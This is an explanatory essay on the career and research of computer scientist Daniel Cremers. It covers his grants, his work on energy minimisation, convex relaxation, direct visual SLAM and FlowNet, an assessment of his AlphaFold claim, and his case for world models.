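# Daniel Cremers: career, research and public role in AI

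## From physics in Heidelberg to a chair in Munich

Daniel Cremers is a German computer scientist who works on computer vision, the study of how machines can recover shape, motion and meaning from images. He first studied physics and mathematics. Since 2009 he has been a full professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he holds the Chair of Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence. According to his TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*, he is also a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning, the Munich Data Science Institute and the Munich unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. In 2016 he received the Leibniz Prize, Germany's most prestigious research award. He has co-founded several companies, including Artisense and SE3 Labs, which makes software that guides military drones. He also speaks publicly about where AI is heading and what Europe should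 do.

### Images, scenes and energy

A camera records a three-dimensional scene as a flat grid of pixels. Each pixel measures the light arriving along one line of sight, but not how far away the surface is. A toy car close to the lens can fill the same pixels as a real car down the street, and a dark patch may be paint or shadow, so infinitely many scenes fit any single photograph. More photographs narrow the choice, since a near point shifts further across the image than a distant one when the camera moves sideways, but some ambiguity remains. *Multi-view Stereo*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls detailed 3D reconstruction from colour images "highly ill-posed", meaning that the data do not fix one answer, because objects hide one another and blank or shiny surfaces offer little that an algorithm can match between views. In *Direct Methods for 3D Reconstruction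 and Visual SLAM*, Cremers traces the problem back more than 100 years to photogrammetry, the measurement of things from photographs.

So an algorithm needs some way to choose among the scenes that fit. An energy function does this by giving every candidate answer a score, with the lowest score marking the best answer. A simple one looks like this:

E(u) = D(u, I) + λR(u)

Here I is the image and u is a candidate answer, such as a distance for every pixel or an outline around an object. The term D grows when u fits the image badly. The term R grows when u is implausible in itself, for example when a surface is jagged although most surfaces are smooth. The number λ sets how much weight R gets relative to D. Suppose I is a grainy photograph of a white wall with a light switch, and u is the cleaned-up picture. If λ is zero, the best u keeps all the grain. If λ is very large, the best u is a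 uniform grey, with the light switch removed along with the grain.

Physicists learn this kind of reasoning early. A hanging chain settles into the curve with the least potential energy, and one can calculate that curve without tracking how the chain swings before it settles. In statistical physics, the branch in which Cremers trained, the probability that a system at temperature T occupies a particular state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant, so a low-energy state is more likely than a high-energy one. Applied to images, this means that the scene with the lowest energy is the most probable one given the photograph.

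Writing down a sensible E is much easier than finding its minimum. Many energies have a large number of valleys, like a mountain range, and an algorithm that only moves downhill stops in whichever valley lies below its starting point. Cremers's first large European grant addressed this problem. In his project text on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, he calls optimisation approaches "practically useless" without efficient algorithms for minimising the energies.

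### Ten years, seven institutions

Cremers studied physics before he moved to computer vision. He received bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics from Heidelberg in 1994, according to *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers*, the biography on his research group's website at TUM. He then spent a year in the United States on a Fulbright scholarship, at Indiana State University and at Stony Brook in New York. Back in Heidelberg, he completed a degree in theoretical physics in 1997. The TUM biography lists it as a master's, while the CV that accompanies his video lecture *How Can We Get 3D-Pictures of Moving Objects with Just One Camera?* uses the German title, diploma. From 1996 to 1998 he also worked at Heidelberg with Franz Wegner and Andreas Mielke, teaching and doing research in statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of matter from the interactions of huge numbers of particles.

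He then spent 1998–99 at the Humboldt University of Berlin's theoretical biology institute with Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist. He first joined a computer vision group in 1999, at the University of Mannheim, under Christoph Schnörr, who supervised his doctorate.

Cremers completed his thesis, *Statistical Shape Knowledge in Variational Image Segmentation*, in 2002. Segmentation means dividing an image into regions, such as an object and its background. A variational method finds the boundary by minimising an energy over all possible curves. If that energy depends only on differences in brightness and on how short and smooth the outline is, the method fails when a lamp post covers part of the object or the background has a similar shade. People can still find the outline because they know roughly what the hidden part looks like. Cremers asked how an algorithm could learn from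 sample outlines which shapes are likely, and use that knowledge while it searches. Researchers call such knowledge a shape prior. In the formula above, this means an R that favours familiar shapes over merely smooth ones. He published a version of the idea with Florian Tischhäuser, Joachim Weickert and Schnörr in 2002, under the title *Diffusion Snakes*.

The doctorate moved him out of physics, and every permanent post he has held since has been in computer science. It also brought him early recognition from the German Association for Pattern Recognition, which gave him its main conference award in 2001 and its Olympus Prize in 2004, and from the German computer science society, which nominated the thesis as the best of its year.

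He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Stefano Soatto's vision lab at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The two wrote *Motion Competition* (2005), about splitting a video into regions that move differently, and returned to shape priors in a 2006 paper with the mathematician Stanley Osher. In 2004 he took what TUM describes as a permanent position at Siemens Corporate Research in Princeton, but he left after a year. A paper he published alone in 2006 extended the Mannheim idea to moving outlines, so that an algorithm could follow a deforming shape through a video.

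In 2005 Cremers received an Emmy Noether grant, which the German Research Foundation (DFG) gives to early-career scientists to set up their own groups. That same year, at 34, he became a professor at the University of Bonn (TUM, 2015), where he led the Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition Group. In 2007 he visited Microsoft Research in Cambridge as a guest of Andrew Blake. During this period he also worked with Kalin Kolev on reconstructing solid objects from several photographs.

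TUM hired him four years later, in 2009, and he added an affiliation in mathematics in 2012. The name of his chair has changed since. An older version of his TUM biography, *Prof. Dr. Daniel Cremers* (2016), from October 2016, gives the name as "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" and lists machine learning near the end of his research interests. The current version gives it as "Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence" and lists machine learning and deep networks directly after computer vision.

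### The Leibniz Prize

The DFG awards the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize each year, normally to about ten researchers who work in Germany. For the 2016 round, its committee picked ten winners from 120 nominees, according to the DFG's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize 2016*. Each received €2.5 million to spend on future research. Cremers received the prize in Berlin on 1 March 2016, but some TUM pages date it to 2015 because the DFG announced the winners that December. He was the only 2016 winner from the engineering sciences. The others included Emmanuelle Charpentier, for the CRISPR-Cas9 method of editing genes, and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

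In its prize citation, the DFG singled out Cremers's work on convex optimisation, which he had developed to the point where it could solve complex non-convex problems in image processing. A convex energy has a single valley floor, so walking downhill from anywhere leads to a best answer. A non-convex one can have many valleys, which is the difficulty described earlier. The DFG credited his algorithms with much better results in reconstructing 3D objects from images, removing noise from pictures and recognising similar 3D forms. It expected later uses in driver assistance and robotics. Prize citations are written to praise the winner, and this one contains no measurements. It does show that his peers at the time valued mathematics with practical uses, and it does not mention neural networks.

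### Five European grants

Much of his other research money has come from the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to fund individual scientists instead of consortia. Its Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants are for successive stages of a researcher's career. The much smaller Proof of Concept Grants go to ERC grant holders who want to find out whether their results could become a product, according to the Munich School of BioEngineering's *Two MSB-PIs awarded ERC Proof-of-Concept Grants*. Cremers has won five ERC grants. The years in the table are those of the ERC's calls for proposals, and a dash marks an unconfirmed amount.

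| Grant | Call | Project | Subject | Sum | Project record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 2009 | ConvexVision | Methods that find the best solution, or nearly the best, to vision problems | — | CORDIS |
| Proof of Concept | 2013 | CopyMe3D | Software that turns scans of people and objects into printable colour models | €149,960 | CORDIS |
| Consolidator | 2014 | 3D Reloaded | Reconstructing and analysing 3D shape from colour and depth cameras | €2,000,000 | CORDIS |
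| Proof of Concept | 2019 | SLAM4AR | Locating a smartphone and mapping its surroundings, for augmented reality | Lump sum | CORDIS |
| Advanced | 2019 | SIMULACRON | Inferring masses, elasticity and forces from video | €3.5 million (his group's figure) | CORDIS |

TUM's university profile dates the Consolidator Grant to 2014 and the Advanced Grant to 2021, while the biography on the group's website gives 2015 and 2020. The funder's records support the group's dates. The European Research Council's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2014 results* (2015), dated 10 March 2015, includes Cremers's name, so he won the grant in 2015 under the 2014 call. The project ran from September 2015 to August 2020, according to the data sheet *3D Reloaded*. His name is also in the council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2019* (2020), a list dated 1 April 2020. The 2021 date probably refers to the start of the work. SIMULACRON's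 third reporting period began in January 2024 and lasted 18 months, and two earlier periods of the same length would put the start in January 2021. His biography also dates the second Proof of Concept Grant to 2018, which is probably a year too early for an award under the 2019 call.

The size of the Advanced Grant is less certain. The TUM Computer Vision Group puts it at €3.5 million. When the European Research Council (2020) announced that year's winners, it gave €2.5 million as the normal limit and €3.5 million as the maximum in exceptional cases, such as the purchase of major equipment or a move from another continent. The group's figure may well be right, but it could also be the maximum rather than the amount awarded.

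Each Proof of Concept Grant built on the results of a larger project. CopyMe3D drew on ConvexVision and on FabliTec, a small spin-off that Cremers and his colleague Jürgen Sturm had founded in March 2013 to sell 3D scanning software. SLAM4AR was meant to bring the mapping methods of 3D Reloaded to ordinary phones, so that someone in an underground station without satellite reception could find the right exit, or a customer could see a virtual sofa in their living room.

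SIMULACRON is the most ambitious of the five. It aims to move from capturing the surfaces of objects to modelling their physics. Given a video of a bouncing ball, the software should build a simulation that reproduces what the camera saw and continues beyond the last frame. In CORDIS's *SIMULACRON*, a report on the period up to June 2025, Cremers compares this to a footballer who times a jump to head the ball into the corner of the goal. He argues that machines will need the same ability to predict if they are to interact properly with people. He also acknowledges the risk that the project will miss its final goal, but writes that the work on shape and reconstruction would still be valuable.

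### Standing in the profession

In 2018 Cremers organised the European Conference on Computer Vision in Munich, which had 3,300 delegates and was, according to TUM, the largest up to then. TUM lists him as a present or former president of the European Computer Vision Association. In 2024 the association gave him and two co-authors its Koenderink award, for a 2014 paper that had stood the test of time. He belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which admits only researchers whom its members nominate, according to TUM's *Daniel Cremers to become member of scientific academy*.

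Citation counts are a rougher measure of influence. On 18 October 2016, his TUM page listed 16,520 Google Scholar citations and an h-index of 66, meaning that 66 of his papers had at least 66 citations each. The latest version, which is undated but must be from 2020 or later, lists 69,691 citations, more than four times as many, and an h-index of 118.

Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Citation totals never fall, and the number of people writing papers on machine learning, and so citing earlier ones, rose steeply in the same years. Each author also gets full credit for the citations of a joint paper. The Prairie Institute's *CREMERS Daniel* puts his output at more than 500 publications, and a research group the size of his produces nearly all its papers jointly. One of the best known, the 2015 paper on the motion-estimating network FlowNet, has nine authors. A citation may also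 show only that somebody used a dataset. In 2012 Cremers and four colleagues published a benchmark for testing how well software tracks a moving camera, and everyone who reports a score on it has reason to cite it, whatever they think of his methods.

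## How his research changed: optimisation, direct mapping and learning

Cremers initially believed that people should write what they know about a scene into an energy function and have a computer minimise it. In the 2010s his group applied this reasoning to moving cameras, and argued that software should compare the raw brightness of pixels instead of tracking a few distinctive points. Since FlowNet in 2015, the group has increasingly relied on neural networks trained on data. The periods overlap, and the newer systems still use much of the older mathematics.

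### Outlines and familiar shapes

In the energy function for finding an object's outline, the candidate answer is a closed curve C. The image term D is low when the pixels inside the curve resemble one another and the pixels outside it also resemble one another. The term R comes from a shape prior learned from sample outlines.

Cremers, Stanley Osher and Stefano Soatto worked out such a prior in 2006, in a paper that TUM counts among his key publications. Suppose someone has traced N silhouettes of a walking person, C₁ to C_N. Let d(C, Cᵢ)² be the area that one of the two silhouettes covers and the other does not. The probability of a new outline is then

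P(C) ∝ (1/N) Σ exp(−d(C, Cᵢ)² / 2σ²), with R(C) = −log P(C)

Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. It places a small bump of probability around each example shape, and σ sets the width of the bumps. The usual alternative was a single bell curve centred on the average shape. This suits walkers badly because averaging a silhouette with the legs together and one with the legs apart gives a blur that no walker's body forms. The three also shifted and scaled outlines to a common centre and size before comparing them, so a figure's position and size in the picture did not affect the comparison.

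The method depends heavily on its examples. A traveller with a large suitcase looks very different from every silhouette in the set, so with a high λ the algorithm will tend to cut the suitcase off. Because the probability has several peaks, the energy has several low points, and the search needs a reasonable starting outline. In 2010 Cremers and Thomas Schoenemann avoided that problem for a single deformable template. They matched template points to pixels by finding the lowest-energy closed path through all the combinations. A computer can find this path without a starting outline, and fast enough to follow an object in live video.

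### Convex relaxation

Convex relaxation tackles the same difficulty more generally. It replaces a hard yes-or-no problem with a smoother one whose best solution can always be found. For example, suppose labelling three pixels in a row "object" adds −2, 1 and −2 to the score being minimised, so the image evidence supports the label for the outer two and is weakly against it for the middle one. Each change of label between neighbours adds a penalty L.

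- Labelling all three costs −2 + 1 − 2 = −3.
- Leaving out the middle one costs −4 + 2L, because the label changes twice.

The two are equal at L = 0.5. Above that, the best answer fills the gap, which is right if the middle pixel is a speck of glare on a car door.

With three pixels one can simply try all eight labellings. A million pixels allow 2 to the power of a million, so the relaxation lets each label take any value from 0 to 1. If the outer labels stay at 1 and the middle one is t, the energy is

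E(t) = −4 + t + 2L(1 − t) = −4 + 2L + (1 − 2L)t

This is a straight line in t, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. The minimum is at t = 0 when L is below 0.5 and at t = 1 when L is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every t is equally good, including 0 and 1. The relaxation allows fractions but still leads to a yes or a no, and the same holds for two-label problems of this type at any size.

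It generally fails with three or more labels. Suppose three pixels all touch one another, and the image rules out label A for the first, B for the second and C for the third. No label suits all three, so at best two pixels agree and the third differs from both, for a total penalty of 2L. If each pixel can instead be half one permitted label and half the other, every pair shares one half and differs in the other. Each pair then adds L/2, for a total of 1.5L. This relaxed optimum is lower than any real answer can achieve, and it has to be rounded to give each pixel a single label. It is still useful because the true minimum cannot lie below it. A rounded answer with a penalty of 2.1L is therefore at most 0.6L above the true minimum.

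Cremers and Kalin Kolev applied relaxation to 3D reconstruction in a 2011 paper. They divided space into small cells, labelled 1 inside the object and 0 outside, and looked for the surface with the smallest area, giving area less weight where the photographs matched. Minimising this weighted area alone would leave no object at all, since that gives zero area. Earlier methods added a term that expanded the object. Cremers and Kolev instead required every line of sight through the object's silhouette to meet the object. The labels along each of these lines must therefore add up to at least 1, while cells on lines outside the silhouette are labelled 0. The relaxed problem remains convex under these constraints. Rounding its solution to 0s and 1s may not give the best possible reconstruction, but the method limits how far from the best it can be.

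Other researchers found exact two-label answers with graph cuts, which treat the pixels as a network and split it in two by cutting the connections with the smallest total weight. A more fundamental objection is that the energy itself can be wrong. If a provably optimal answer is wrong, better optimisation cannot help, because the fault lies in D, R or λ, all chosen by a person. The DFG gave Cremers the Leibniz Prize for solving the minimisation problem just as other researchers were beginning to learn the function from data.

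### Comparing pixels instead of landmarks

A robot or phone moving through a building has to work out where it is while it maps its surroundings, a problem called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). For years the dominant approach was to pick out distinctive points, such as the corners of a window, and find them again in later images. The best-known example is ORB-SLAM, which researchers at the University of Zaragoza published in 2015. It adjusts its estimates of the camera's path and the map to minimise the distance, in pixels, between where each point should appear in an image and where the software found it. It doesn't use the rest of the image after choosing the points.

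A direct method skips the selection of landmarks and compares brightness. LSD-SLAM, by Jakob Engel, Thomas Schöps and Cremers (2014), works with a single camera. Let p be a pixel in an earlier frame i, and d its inverse depth, meaning one divided by its distance. The software

1. turns p and d into a point in space,
2. moves that point according to a guess at the camera's rotation R and shift t,
3. projects it into the new frame j, where it lands at pixel p′, and
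4. takes the difference in brightness, r = Iᵢ(p) − Iⱼ(p′).

It then estimates the motion by minimising the sum of r²/σ² over many pixels, where σ² is larger for pixels whose depth is uncertain, and it limits the influence of extreme errors. After estimating the motion, it uses the new frame to improve the depths. It keeps depths wherever brightness changes noticeably, including along edges, so the map shows outlines of the room rather than just scattered corners.

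The weak spot is step 4, which assumes that a surface looks equally bright in both frames. Cameras adjust their exposure all the time. Engel, Koltun and Cremers (2016), in *Direct Sparse Odometry*, built that adjustment into the formula. Their system, DSO, first corrects each image for the camera's response to light and for the darkening towards the edge of the lens. The error of one point is then

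E = Σ w ‖ (Iⱼ[p′] − bⱼ) − (tⱼe^{aⱼ} / tᵢe^{aᵢ}) (Iᵢ[p] − bᵢ) ‖

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are exposure times, and a and b account for any remaining change in brightness. If a pixel measures 60 at an exposure of 10 milliseconds and 118 at 20 milliseconds, and a and b are zero, the predicted value is 120 and the error is 2. Comparing the two measurements directly would give an error of 58. The sum runs over eight pixels around the point, because one brightness value is not enough to determine a depth. The weight w is smaller where brightness changes steeply, since a tiny misplacement there causes a large error. The double bars stand for the Huber norm, which grows more slowly for large errors, so a moving object such as a passing cyclist distorts the result less.

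DSO adds up this error over about 2,000 points and seven recent frames, and adjusts depths, camera positions and brightness settings together. LSD-SLAM smoothed its depth map, which ties neighbouring depths together and makes such a joint calculation too slow for live video. DSO drops the smoothing, so its points are independent. Each point has one unknown, its depth, whereas a landmark has three. The drawback is that the total error has many more local minima, so as a rule of thumb the starting guess must already put p′ within one or two pixels of the right place.

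Engel and colleagues tested DSO against ORB-SLAM on three video collections: 50 sequences from TUM (105 minutes, indoors and outdoors), 11 recorded by a small drone (19 minutes) and 8 computer-generated ones (4.5 minutes). They ran every sequence forwards and backwards five times, for a total of 800 runs, and did twice as many with the default settings. DSO was more accurate and lost track less often on the TUM and computer-generated videos. On the drone videos, ORB-SLAM was more accurate but failed more often. Those videos lack the brightness calibration that DSO benefits from, and the drone often returned the way it came, so ORB-SLAM could recognise old landmarks. When the team stopped ORB-SLAM from using points unseen for more than ten seconds, its accuracy fell to about DSO's level.

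The comparison favours DSO in one respect, because the team switched off ORB-SLAM's ability to recognise a place after a long loop and correct the whole map. They did this to test motion tracking alone. DSO lacked this ability, which a robot that patrols a building for an hour needs. The experiments on DSO itself are more informative because they change only one thing at a time. Limiting DSO to corners made it clearly worse, which supports the central claim that edges and faint shading carry useful information. Using more than about 500 points hardly helped.

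In the same paper, the team warped the images slightly and found that DSO deteriorated fast while ORB-SLAM was barely affected, which is the best argument for the rival approach. Ordinary phone cameras warp images this way because they read them out line by line while the phone moves. Engel and colleagues concluded that direct methods work better for cameras built for machines, and landmarks for smartphones and webcams unless the software also models the line-by-line readout. This makes the aim of SLAM4AR, the later European project to bring the group's mapping to phones, harder to achieve than it sounds.

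LSD-SLAM won the 2024 Koenderink Award, the TUM Computer Vision Group announced that October. Although the system was influential, it failed on most of the sequences in tests in 2016, mainly because it didn't account for changes in exposure. Its successor fixed this within two years but still estimated motion from brightness alone.

### FlowNet and the turn to learning

Optical flow is the apparent movement of every pixel from one video frame to the next. From 1981, when Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck published their method, researchers mostly computed it by minimising an energy. One term penalised changes in a pixel's brightness as it moved, and another penalised differences in motion between neighbouring pixels. Cremers had built his career on problems of this kind.

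FlowNet, which his group published in 2015 with Thomas Brox's group in Freiburg, did away with the minimisation. A convolutional network, which slides the same small learned filters across an image, took in two frames and output the flow. Training needed examples with known flow, but the true motion of every pixel in a real video is very hard to measure. The researchers therefore made their own examples by pasting computer-generated chairs onto photographs and moving them. Although these scenes were unrealistic, the trained network coped with realistic film and street scenes, at 5 to 10 frames per second.

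The best hand-designed methods were still more accurate than FlowNet on the standard tests, though a Freiburg-led successor caught up in 2017. One version of FlowNet also had human knowledge about matching built in, through a layer that compares patches of the two frames. FlowNet mattered because it showed that a network could learn a task of precise measurement, when many people thought of such networks as tools for naming the objects in a picture. It also moved the slow search for a solution into training, whereas an energy method repeats that search for every pair of frames.

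Much of the group's recent work tries to remove the remaining need for known answers. The group presented CUPS in April 2025 and SceneDINO that July, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *#cremers* news listing. CUPS divides a street scene into regions and individual objects, while SceneDINO estimates a whole 3D scene from one image, including the parts hidden behind other things. Both learn without human labels and take their training signal partly from geometry. Two views of a street must be consistent with a single 3D scene, so a wrong guess about depth or motion produces a mismatch.

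CoProU-VO, which won the best paper award at the German pattern recognition conference in 2025, is even closer to the earlier work. It estimates a camera's motion from video and learns from the brightness error used in LSD-SLAM. A network predicts the depths and the motion, and the software uses them to project one frame into the other, then corrects the network based on the difference in brightness. DSO reduces this error by adjusting the depths and camera positions for one video, while CoProU-VO adjusts the network's weights over many videos. Pedestrians and moving cars distort the comparison in both methods, so CoProU-VO's network also estimates how far to trust each pixel and combines the estimates from both frames.

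In blind matching, which MCML described in January 2026, optimisation itself returns. One network turns pictures into lists of numbers, another does the same for words, and nobody tells the computer which picture belongs to which word. Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Cremers use the distances within each set. If pictures of cats lie near those of dogs and far from those of aeroplanes, and the words are arranged in a similar way, one can look for the pairing that makes the two patterns of distance agree best:

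minimise Σ (distance between pictures i and j − distance between their assigned words)²

Ten concepts can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and no known fast method always finds the best one. The distances come from learning, but choosing the pairing means minimising an energy over yes-or-no choices, the kind of problem Cremers studied before 2015. He also still works on classical mapping. He is one of five editors of the *SLAM Handbook*, an 18-chapter account of the field's theory and systems that Cambridge University Press published in 2026.

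### Did his group anticipate AlphaFold?

In a 2026 interview, Cremers claimed that his team's early work with networks "anticipated the ideas behind AlphaFold years before DeepMind", as MCML paraphrased him in *Daniel Cremers Featured in Everlast AI* (2026). AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

The group published a paper on this problem in 2016, *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks* (Golkov, Skwark and colleagues). Its co-authors included Dosovitskiy and Brox, who were first and last author on FlowNet. The method uses the fact that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein and one of them mutates, the other often changes to compensate. Related proteins from many species therefore hold evidence of which positions are in contact. A model from statistical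 physics, the Potts model, separates direct links between positions from indirect ones. It gives a 21 × 21 table of numbers for every pair of positions, with a row and a column for each of the 20 amino acids and for a gap.

Until then, the leading method had reduced each table to a single score. Golkov and colleagues kept all 441 numbers and treated the protein as an image in which each pair of positions was a pixel and its 441 numbers were the pixel's colours. A three-layer network turned this image into a map of contacts. They trained it on 231 proteins and tested it on 89 from CASP11, a round of the contest in which groups predict protein structures that are not yet public. The most useful contacts are those between positions far apart in the sequence. When the network predicted as many of these contacts as the protein has amino acids, 43.0% were correct. MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor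 in that contest, reached 33.9%, and an older method that used the same tables reached 28.5%. MetaPSICOV stayed slightly ahead on the top-ranked short-range contacts and on proteins with few known relatives.

The idea worked, but others had it too. In September 2016, Wang, Sun and colleagues also treated the contact map as an image in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, using a very deep type of network from computer vision. On 105 CASP11 targets they scored 55% on the corresponding measure, against 35% for MetaPSICOV. The two papers define a contact differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but MetaPSICOV scores almost the same in both. Wang and colleagues improved on MetaPSICOV by about 20 percentage points, and Cremers's group by 9. Some of that gap may come from training data, since Wang and colleagues used 6,767 proteins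 and Golkov's team deliberately kept its set small. Wang and colleagues also used their predicted contacts to fold proteins and got 203 of 579 right, compared with 79 using MetaPSICOV's contacts.

DeepMind entered the contest in 2018. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) describe its system in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*. Like the network in the Munich paper, DeepMind's takes the full table of couplings for each pair of amino acids as well as the single score, which is a distinctive choice. Otherwise the system is very different. Its network has 220 blocks of layers, was trained on about 29,000 protein domains, and predicts how far apart two amino acids are instead of whether they touch. The system then converts the distances into an energy and folds the protein by reducing that energy step by step. This last step is closer to Cremers's work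 of 2006 than to his protein paper. Senior and colleagues cite Wang's paper but not Golkov's, so direct influence is unlikely, though possible.

The second version of AlphaFold made the name famous. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call it a completely different model from the first. They describe the earlier approach as converting one "image", of evolutionary couplings, into another, of distances, which is a fair description of the 2016 work in Munich and Chicago. The new system learns from the related sequences themselves, passes information back and forth between sequences and pairs of positions, and outputs the coordinates of the atoms directly. In the 2020 contest, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

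The claim therefore holds for one component of the first AlphaFold, which Cremers's group worked on about two years before DeepMind. The group shares the credit with at least one other team, which got better results at the time. The claim does not extend to the design that brought predictions close to experimental accuracy. The field also seems to have taken limited notice of the Munich paper by Golkov and colleagues, which has 31 Scopus citations according to TUM's research portal.

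## Directing the Munich Center for Machine Learning and speaking on AI and Europe

Cremers made the AlphaFold claim as a director of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). The centre publicises many of his interviews, which extend well beyond computer vision to self-driving cars, free will and how Germany can keep up in AI. His most definite prediction is that the next breakthrough will be world models, AI systems that represent the physical world and predict how it will change.

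### A centre shared by two universities

TUM and Munich's other large university, LMU, run MCML jointly. It dates from 2018, has about 600 staff and is one of six German "AI competence centers", according to Wikipedia's *Munich Center for Machine Learning*. The federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria fund it. Cremers and Daniel Rückert of TUM direct the center with Bernd Bischl and Thomas Seidl of LMU. Cremers was a director by August 2022, when MCML reported that he and Bischl had spoken to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* as directors.

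The centre links existing research groups at the two universities. It also pays for doctoral students to work abroad. Two of Cremers's students used this programme, Maolin Gao to go to Stanford and Viktoria Ehm to the École Polytechnique in France. In November 2026, the centre's researchers presented their work at the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz and the engine maker MTU Aero Engines.

The number of papers MCML counts as its own has grown quickly. For NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, it announced 7 papers in 2021 and 54 in 2025, including workshop papers. Most of the increase came from more people taking part. MCML tagged 9 of its researchers in the 2021 announcement and 36 in the 2025 one, so the number of papers per tagged researcher rose only from about 0.8 to 1.5.

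Cremers is also a director of the ELLIS unit in Munich and of the Munich Data Science Institute. ELLIS has units and larger institutes, such as the one in Tübingen. According to ELLIS, a unit invests at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years and must commit at least €300,000 a year to the network's joint activities. An institute needs about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that rises to €30 million within ten years. Through ELLIS, doctoral applicants can apply to many labs across Europe with one form. The Munich Data Science Institute organised a careers fair with MCML and a graduate school in 2026.

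### The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence

On 20 November 2026, MCML announced that it was part of the new European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which the European Commission had selected to pilot a "distributed, virtual institute" for frontier and fundamental AI research. The researchers share a programme but stay at their own institutions, so ELAI doesn't need a new campus.

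This closely matches an earlier Commission call for proposals, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, which ELAI probably won. The call asks a consortium of leading AI institutes to write a research agenda for the next five years, with explicit targets and milestones. The institutes must also support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, some of them supervised jointly by several institutes, and invite other European labs to come forward during the first year. A partner that wants to sell its results, or license them exclusively to a company, has to notify the funding authority, which can object until four years after the project ends. This rule could matter at a centre whose professors start companies.

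The German grant guide reflecta lists €17 million for the call, about as much as seven normal-sized ERC Advanced Grants. Divided among several institutes, the money would pay for a good number of young researchers, but it would not be enough to train a model that could compete with those of the big American companies.

The call belongs to a larger programme, RAISE, which the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million. Jones (2025), in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China*, describes RAISE as a digital hub that will give companies and countries access to computing power, talent, funding and data. Much of RAISE concerns the use of AI in other sciences, such as cancer research and disaster forecasting, but the call ELAI appears to have won is for research on AI itself.

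### World models after ChatGPT

In May 2026 Cremers told the technology channel Everlast AI that the next major breakthrough would be world models, not ChatGPT. According to MCML's summary, he argued that AI's future depends on systems that understand and predict the three-dimensional physical world, and that robots and self-driving cars need this ability above all.

At its simplest, a world model is a function

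s′ = f(s, a)

where s is the present state of the surroundings, a is an action and s′ is the state the model predicts will follow. A machine can try out many actions inside the model, score the predicted results and carry out the action with the best score. This resembles the energy minimisation of Cremers's early work, except that the candidates are now actions instead of outlines or depths.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. The state s contains the positions and speeds of both, and a is how hard the car brakes. If the brakes take half a second to act, hard braking (7 metres per second squared) stops the car after about 21 metres. Gentle braking (3 metres per second squared) takes about 39 metres, which is too far. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses a three-metre lane in two seconds, and the gently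 braking car needs 2.7 seconds to reach her path, so gentle braking is safe if she keeps walking. If she stops halfway, the car hits her at about 27 kilometres per hour. So f has to predict what people will do as well as how cars slow down, and allow for several possible futures.

A language model is trained on a different task, predicting the next piece of a text. It can learn a lot of physics this way, because people write about braking distances and falling cups. The best argument for Cremers's view is that text leaves out most of the information needed to act in the physical world. The sentence "The cup is near the edge of the table" doesn't give the distance in centimetres, the cup's weight or how slippery it is, which a robot needs to handle the cup. SIMULACRON, his largest European project, aims to infer such quantities from video.

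Others are working towards the same goal in different ways. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports on Google's Genie, which generates scenes that respond to a user's actions, unlike the fixed clips of an ordinary video generator. Genie learns to generate the next picture directly, while SIMULACRON aims for explicit shapes, masses and forces, which an engineer can check by measurement. The learned approach works better for things that are hard to describe in equations, such as a crowd, but it can produce a convincing picture in which a chair has moved ten centimetres for no reason.

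The Google researchers say in the heise interview that robots need a world model, and the headline compares the field today to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. In Europe, the French lab Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen have founded KE:SAI, a non-profit laboratory for world models and AI that acts in the physical world, according to the Tübingen AI Center. Cremers's view therefore has serious support, but mostly from people who build world models. Cremers also has a commercial interest, because his company SE3 Labs develops technology that helps machines understand and navigate their surroundings, according to MCML's *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in the New York Times* (2026).

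### Could a language model control a robot?

Cremers's prediction would be in doubt if a general-purpose language model could control a robot well, because world models should be much better suited to that task. Suppose a language model controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks and succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts.

That would be awkward for Cremers's argument, because if a robot needs a separate kind of AI to understand space and motion, a general language model should fail nearly every time. Such models also improve with each release, so it would be unwise to base the case for world models on the 40 failures.

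Still, 60% would be far from what a working robot needs. A robot that manages each step of a five-step job 60% of the time will finish the whole job in about 8% of attempts, unless it can notice a mistake and try again. The figure would also be imprecise, because with 100 independent attempts the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 50% and 70%. A total over ten tasks can also hide whether a model lacks particular skills or is generally unreliable. A model that always succeeds at six tasks and almost never at the other four gets about the same score as one that succeeds about 60% of the time at each. Simulation makes things easier too, because a simulated robot does not have worn joints or a dirty camera unless somebody programs them in.

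The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a world model. Current language models also learn from images, and nothing prevents a network trained on text and images from developing its own version of f. If a language model can do so, Cremers is right about what robots need but wrong to contrast world models with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's successors would be turning into world models. One could investigate this by asking the language model where a box will end up before the robot pushes it, and comparing its error with a dedicated world model's. A second experiment could let the language model consult a dedicated world model and measure whether the robot succeeds more often.

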